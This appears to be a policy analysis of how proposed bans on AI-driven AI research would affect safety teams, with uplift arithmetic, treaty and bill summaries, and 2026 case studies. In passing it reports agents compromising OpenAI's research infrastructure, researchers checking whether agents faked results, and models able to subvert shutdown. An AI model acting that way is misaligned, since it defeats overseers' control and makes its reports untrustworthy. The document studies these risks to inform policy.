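Safety research may gain more than capabilities research from the same uplift, because many safety experiments use small models and need few chips, so researchers' time is a larger part of what limits them. In Redwood's formula, this would mean a higher exponent for staff. If that exponent were 0.7 for a safety team, and all of the team's progress came from research rather than larger training runs, a fourfold uplift would make its research about 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.75 times for AI progress as a whole. The team would need an uplift of only about 2.2 to match that 1.75.

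Safety teams may well speed up less, however. Agents do best on problems with a clear score, and a safety team often has to work out what to measure first. That makes p in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that agents speed up, smaller for a safety team. Suppose agents make part of the work five times as fast for two teams. A capabilities team that spends 60% of its time on that part would work about 1.9 times as fast overall, while a safety team that spends 40% of its time on it, because its members spend longer reading transcripts and arguing about definitions, would work about 1.5 times as fast.

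Checking agents' work can remove part of even that gain. If agents cut 16 hours of a safety researcher's 40-hour week to 3.2, the week's work takes 27.2 hours. Spending six more hours making sure that an agent didn't fake a result would raise the total to 33.2 hours and lower the speed-up to 1.2 times. A capabilities researcher who wants a training script to run faster can often check the result by timing the script.

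The speedup probably varies more among safety projects than it does between safety and capabilities work. A team that trains known faults out of small models could plausibly speed up more than Anthropic as a whole. A team trying to determine whether a model has hidden goals might write its code in a tenth of the time but reach an answer hardly any sooner.

Safety teams also have to keep up with the models they study. If agents help a team do 1.5 times as much research per month, but models improve twice as fast as before, the team completes a quarter less research for each step in capability. It can therefore fall behind even if its members correctly report that agents have made them much more productive.

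## How much would a ban on AI improving AI disrupt safety research?

The disruption would depend mainly on what the ban prohibited. If it only stopped companies from training stronger models, safety teams would keep the agents they have now. If it stopped all use of AI in AI research, a team that agents had made twice as productive would lose half its output, at least at first. Current proposals cover this whole range, and few if any explicitly exempt safety research.

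### What the proposals would remove

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Companies could still run existing models under inspection, so safety teams would keep their current agents and lose only the better ones that would have come later.

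The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The article on restricted research permits work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, but doesn't mention safety research. A new way to detect deception would probably be legal, but a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably might not be, because it could also make them more capable. An international body would decide such cases, and could classify research as "controlled" (permitted but monitored) instead of banning it.

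Most small safety experiments would stay well below the limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit. In Anthropic's study of ten faults, agents trained a small model for about half an hour per attempt, so an attempt would have needed roughly 5,600 H100s to reach that limit. The effect on experiments with frontier models would depend largely on how the limits treat further training of an existing model, since many frontier models already exceed the upper limit.

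However, the draft's focus on training may be out of date. Scher and colleagues chose it because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. They add that a model able to automate much of AI development would require controls on its use too. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. By the same reasoning, a treaty negotiated now would probably have to restrict what agents may work on, and safety teams would then need permission to use them.

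*Keep The Future Human*, a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would stop AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. It would still allow narrow systems and passive "oracles" that answer questions. A coding agent that runs experiments overnight is much more autonomous than an oracle, so safety teams might be able to keep using today's agents, under tight controls, but would not get much stronger ones.

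On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The effect on safety teams would depend on the bill's unusually broad definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The regulator could argue that the best current models already qualify. It would then have to supervise their destruction, and safety researchers would lose both their best agents and the models they most need to study.

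The summary includes no exemption for safety research. However, the regulator it describes would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, so someone would still have to do that kind of safety work.

Other proposals target agents more directly. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would prohibit "precursors such as automated AI research". ControlAI also drafted a British bill, which its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes as restricting precursors too. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026, but as a private member's bill it has little chance of becoming law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

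The share of this work that a ban on "automated" research would stop depends on how the ban defines "automated". A ban starting at AL4, where the agent leads and a person supervises, would have covered 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, while one starting at AL5 would have covered none. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An agent at AL4 might satisfy that rule if a researcher approved each experiment.

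The strictest rule comes from *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AI may improve another AI. The rule covers systems produced by mathematical optimisation, including all large language models, but not software that people write by hand. Read literally, it would stop a safety researcher from using Claude to train a fault out of a small model, because removing a fault is an improvement.

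Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a much narrower rule in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else would have access to it. Independent safety organisations would lose nothing, while the leading company's own safety team might have to use the second-best model. Howard offered the rule as what companies should do if they mean what they say about the danger of AI, but he doesn't want to slow AI down himself.

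The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A complete shutdown would also stop safety researchers from studying the model when they had most reason to, unless the order exempted them.

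| What the rule removes | Proposals | What a safety team loses | Most relevant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future stronger models only | Scher and colleagues; Keep The Future Human; Sanders and Casar, read narrowly | Nothing at first, then the gains from better agents | How fast uplift is growing |
| Agents that lead research | ControlAI's list of policies; probably the British bill | Tasks at AL4 or above | Share of safety work at AL4 |
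| All AI assistance in AI research | *A Narrow Path*, read literally | Every agent it uses for research | Uplift compared with no AI |
| The frontier models themselves | AI Kill Switch Act; Sanders and Casar, read broadly | Its best agents and some of the models it studies | Uplift of the best model over the next best |

Two other initiatives would not ban anything. One is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatories from AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

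The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to the statement. It would let federal evaluators ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that no person reviews, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office. If evaluators also asked for those figures by team, they could find out how much safety research a ban would affect before anyone imposed one.

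### Turning uplift into loss

If agents multiply a team's output by S, a team that loses them keeps 1/S of its output:

loss = 1 − 1/S

An uplift of 1.3 means a loss of 23%, an uplift of 2 means 50%, and an uplift of 4 means 75%. This range covers most of the serious estimates, including the average of about 2 in METR's survey and the median of about 4 at Anthropic.

People who disagree a lot about uplift may disagree much less about how much safety research a ban would lose. Raising the uplift from 4 to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls triples the claimed benefit, but it raises the loss only from 75% to 92%. The difference between 1.3 and 2 matters more, because it more than doubles the loss.

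The formula gives the loss in what people produce, but research also needs chips, which the team would keep. If a safety team's research speed scales with its staff to the power of 0.7, the exponent used earlier, an uplift of 4 makes its research about 2.6 times as fast. Losing the agents would then slow its research by 62% instead of 75%. With an uplift of 2, it would slow by 38%.

If a rule removes only some of the help from AI, the loss depends on the ratio of a team's uplift after the rule to its uplift before. A team whose uplift falls from 4 to 3 because it has to use an older model keeps three quarters of its output. A freeze on stronger models would reduce output later, not immediately. If agents would otherwise have doubled a team's uplift over the next year, then in a year the team would be producing half of what it would have produced without the freeze.

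The effect of a ban on agents that lead research is harder to work out, because people could still do the same tasks with agents under closer direction. The invented researcher who tests monitors spends four hours of her 40-hour week on AL4 tasks that would take her 36 hours by hand. If she had to do those tasks without any AI, the week's work would take 72 hours, so she would complete about 56% as much per week. If she could direct agents closely, as she does for her AL3 tasks, the AL4 tasks would take about half as long as by hand. The week's work would then take 53 hours, and she would keep 75% of her output. If she couldn't use agents for any of her work, it would take 90 hours and she would keep 44%.

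A ban that started at AL3 would have covered over 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, more than three times as much as a ban that started at AL4.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that researchers would work as fast as they did before they had agents. Many would be slower than that for a while. Some haven't written code for months, and newer staff may never have built a large experiment by hand.

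Safety teams would also inherit code that nobody has read. Suppose a team has 50,000 lines of agent-written evaluation code and a researcher can read 250 lines an hour. Reading it all would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, before any changes were made. Unread code could be a serious problem even for people who used it every day. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

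On the other hand, a team wouldn't have to replace everything its agents did. Suppose a team has an uplift of 2, and a quarter of its output is dashboards and other extras it would never have built by hand. If the extras are worth half as much per hour as its other work, losing its agents would reduce the value of its output by about 43% rather than 50%, because it would drop the extras first. It would also choose its experiments more carefully if each one took longer.

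A team that lost its agents could also use the money it saved to hire more people. Suppose ten researchers each cost $2,000 a day and use $600 of inference a day, the median at OpenAI in August. The savings would pay for three more people. At an uplift of 2, the team's output would fall from the equivalent of 20 unaided researchers to 13, a loss of 35%. At October's median of $2,400, the savings would pay for 12 more people, and the team would produce slightly more than before. The October result is likely too optimistic, because API prices probably overstate OpenAI's costs and few organisations could find 12 good safety researchers at short notice.

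But a broad ban might make them easier to find, because it would leave many capabilities researchers with less to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and expect that their treaty could leave some experts unemployed. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. A similar programme could pay AI researchers to work on safety. The researchers would need time to learn the field, and inspectors would want to check that they had really switched to safety work.

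### Would safety research lose more than capabilities research?

The compute figures that Anthropic published for one week in July 2026 allow a rough comparison. Safety research used 6% of the company's research and development compute, but 12% of the part that agents drove. If agents drove a fraction a of all research and development compute, their share of each kind of work was:

safety research: 0.12a / 0.06 = 2a

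everything else: 0.88a / 0.94 ≈ 0.94a

For example, if agents drove 30% of all compute, they drove 60% of the compute for safety research and about 28% of the rest. By this measure, a ban on agent-driven research would disrupt safety research a little more than twice as much as other research. The ratio is the same for any agent share of total compute up to 50%, when agents would drive all of the safety compute.

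This holds only if both percentages use the same definition of safety research and the agent-driven compute is part of the total. "Everything else" also includes safety classifiers and research with mixed purposes, which Anthropic left out of the 6%. Because of rounding, the true shares could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5% and from 11.5% to 12.5%, so the ratio could be between about 1.9 and 2.5.

The bigger weakness is that the figures cover only one week, so a single large training run launched by people could account for the whole difference.

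In its first weeks, a ban could well disrupt safety research more than capabilities research, because a company could continue a training run that people had already designed and launched, while safety experiments that depended on agents would stop. Over a year or two, the difference would probably shrink, because capabilities research would also suffer once the company needed new ideas and experiments for its next model.

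The share of compute used by agent-launched experiments would also overstate how much research a ban would prevent. If agents launched experiments that used 60% of a team's compute, the team would still have that compute after a ban. Researchers would launch some of those experiments themselves, and would probably pick the most useful ones.

### Two interruptions in 2026

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of a ban by taking agents away from a safety team. Two interruptions in the summer of 2026 provide partial evidence.

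On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra, its strongest class of models, went to testing safety and security improvements.

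On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, Astra's chip allocation fell by another 59.2% over the following week, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. Astra must therefore have been using about a quarter of the chips, and the total fell by only about 2%.

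Researchers had apparently moved much of their work to models that the new rules didn't cover. A ban limited to the strongest models might have a similar result. Safety teams could use older models and would lose less than the formula suggests, but the same would be true of capabilities teams, so the ban would slow AI progress less than its supporters hoped.

OpenAI's restrictions, however, limited the training of certain models and where those models could run. They didn't ban agents, and researchers used coding agents more heavily than before. OpenAI also measured chip use rather than research results, and didn't report separately on its safety teams. Still, the episode shows that a company can put most of a restricted model's compute into safety work for a few weeks, at least when it needs that work to resume training.

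In the other interruption, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models entirely. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* also covers the episode, under the heading "White House Pauses AI Deployment".

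Neither Anthropic nor any outside safety organisation seems to have published evidence on whether the withdrawal affected safety work. Outside teams probably lost little, since Claude Fable 5 had been generally available for only three days. They could also still use older models, and Anthropic itself used Claude Opus 4.8 for its study of ten faults that summer.

The effect inside Anthropic is harder to guess. US export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export even if both people are in the United States. If the order worked this way, some of Anthropic's safety researchers could have lost access while their American colleagues kept it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its safety teams' agent use and number of experiments for the weeks before, during and after the withdrawal. The 19 days were too short to show the effects of a long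 ban, but they might show how quickly people switched to other models and how much their work slowed.

### Keeping pace or buying time

Companies that build research agents argue that safety research will need these agents to keep up. OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because the work could help solve alignment and build defences against more capable AI. Without agents, safety teams would lose that help just as models became harder to monitor. OpenAI adds that this potential benefit is not a reason to pursue rapid self-improvement, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

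Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, though they accept that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today. They argue that the first AI systems as capable as people may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust these systems with alignment research, or get useful work out of them without trusting them, before anyone had shown how to do either.

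This is a good argument against racing to build an automated researcher in the hope that it will solve alignment, but a much weaker one against letting a safety researcher use today's agents to write evaluation code. Anthropic's agents have made real progress on problems with a clear score, and people can check much of that work. Agents have done badly on open questions, so a ban would disrupt that research less.

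Supporters of a slowdown reply that safety teams would have less to keep up with. Kahn reports that Pachocki has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said development may need pacing to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic urged a global pause. None of these statements supports taking agents away from safety researchers.

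How much a slowdown helps depends on whether safety teams most need to keep pace with new models or to solve existing problems quickly. Suppose agents let a safety team do 1.5 times as much research per month, while models improve twice as fast. A ban that returned both to their old pace would cut the team's monthly research by a third, but the team would do a third more research for each step in capability. That is a good trade if most of the team's work is understanding each new generation of models before the next arrives, but not if the urgent problem is people misusing existing models.

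The same arithmetic applies to a complete halt. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in three years, and agents would make safety teams four times as productive throughout. Without agents, the teams would need 12 years to do the same work. If agents only doubled productivity, the teams would need six years. A five-year halt would be too short in either case, but the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for would be long enough.

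The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let existing models keep running. If safety teams could use them, they would get the extra years and keep the uplift. Buying time is therefore a much stronger argument for limiting training than for banning all AI assistance, at least if inspectors can make sure that nobody uses existing agents to advance capabilities.

A ban in one country would give safety teams much less time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If agents now double American safety teams' research speed, and the ban took those agents away, the teams would do only as much research in those six months as they now do in three.

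The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, opposes acting too broadly too soon. It finds good evidence that companies are moving rapidly towards fully automated research, but says people understand much less about how far this would accelerate AI and what risks it would bring. It supports some preparation now, partly because it fears that a public backlash could otherwise lead to "poorly-reasoned policy measures" such as broad bans. This worry seems sensible for safety research in particular, since legislators in a hurry are unlikely to work out which agents safety teams need.

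### An exemption for safety work

The obvious solution is to let safety teams keep their agents. Dean and Larsen's proposal to move compute away from capabilities research takes roughly this approach, but it counts work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research.

A ban that exempted safety research would be hard to enforce for agents. An agent that trains a small model to stop flattering users needs much the same code, data tools and debugging skills as one that trains it to get better at maths. An agent could also make an evaluation run twice as fast for a safety team, and the capabilities team could use the faster version the next day.

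Inspectors would have trouble telling permitted research from banned research. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, while an agent's contribution to a new training method might be a few hundred lines of code.

The difficulty depends on how the exemption is written. An exemption for safety teams would be simple, but a company could move people or projects into those teams. An exemption based on a project's purpose would fit the aim better, but inspectors would have to judge what researchers intended. A list of permitted tasks would be the easiest to check. It could include running evaluations, attacking classifiers, searching transcripts for signs of deception and making graphs. The treaty already takes a similar approach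 to medium-sized training runs, in which developers could use only approved methods. It would also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research.

Severe penalties would make a vague exemption much less useful. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get around their bill, and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. A company's lawyers would probably stop any legal safety project that a prosecutor might mistake for capabilities research.

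A list of permitted tasks would protect much of safety teams' everyday work, but it would probably leave out new training methods, because these are the most likely to improve capabilities too. Both of the large safety studies that Anthropic's agents carried out were searches for such methods. For example, a way to train a strong model well on a weaker model's flawed labels would help safety researchers supervise the strong model, but it would also help companies train more capable models on imperfect data.
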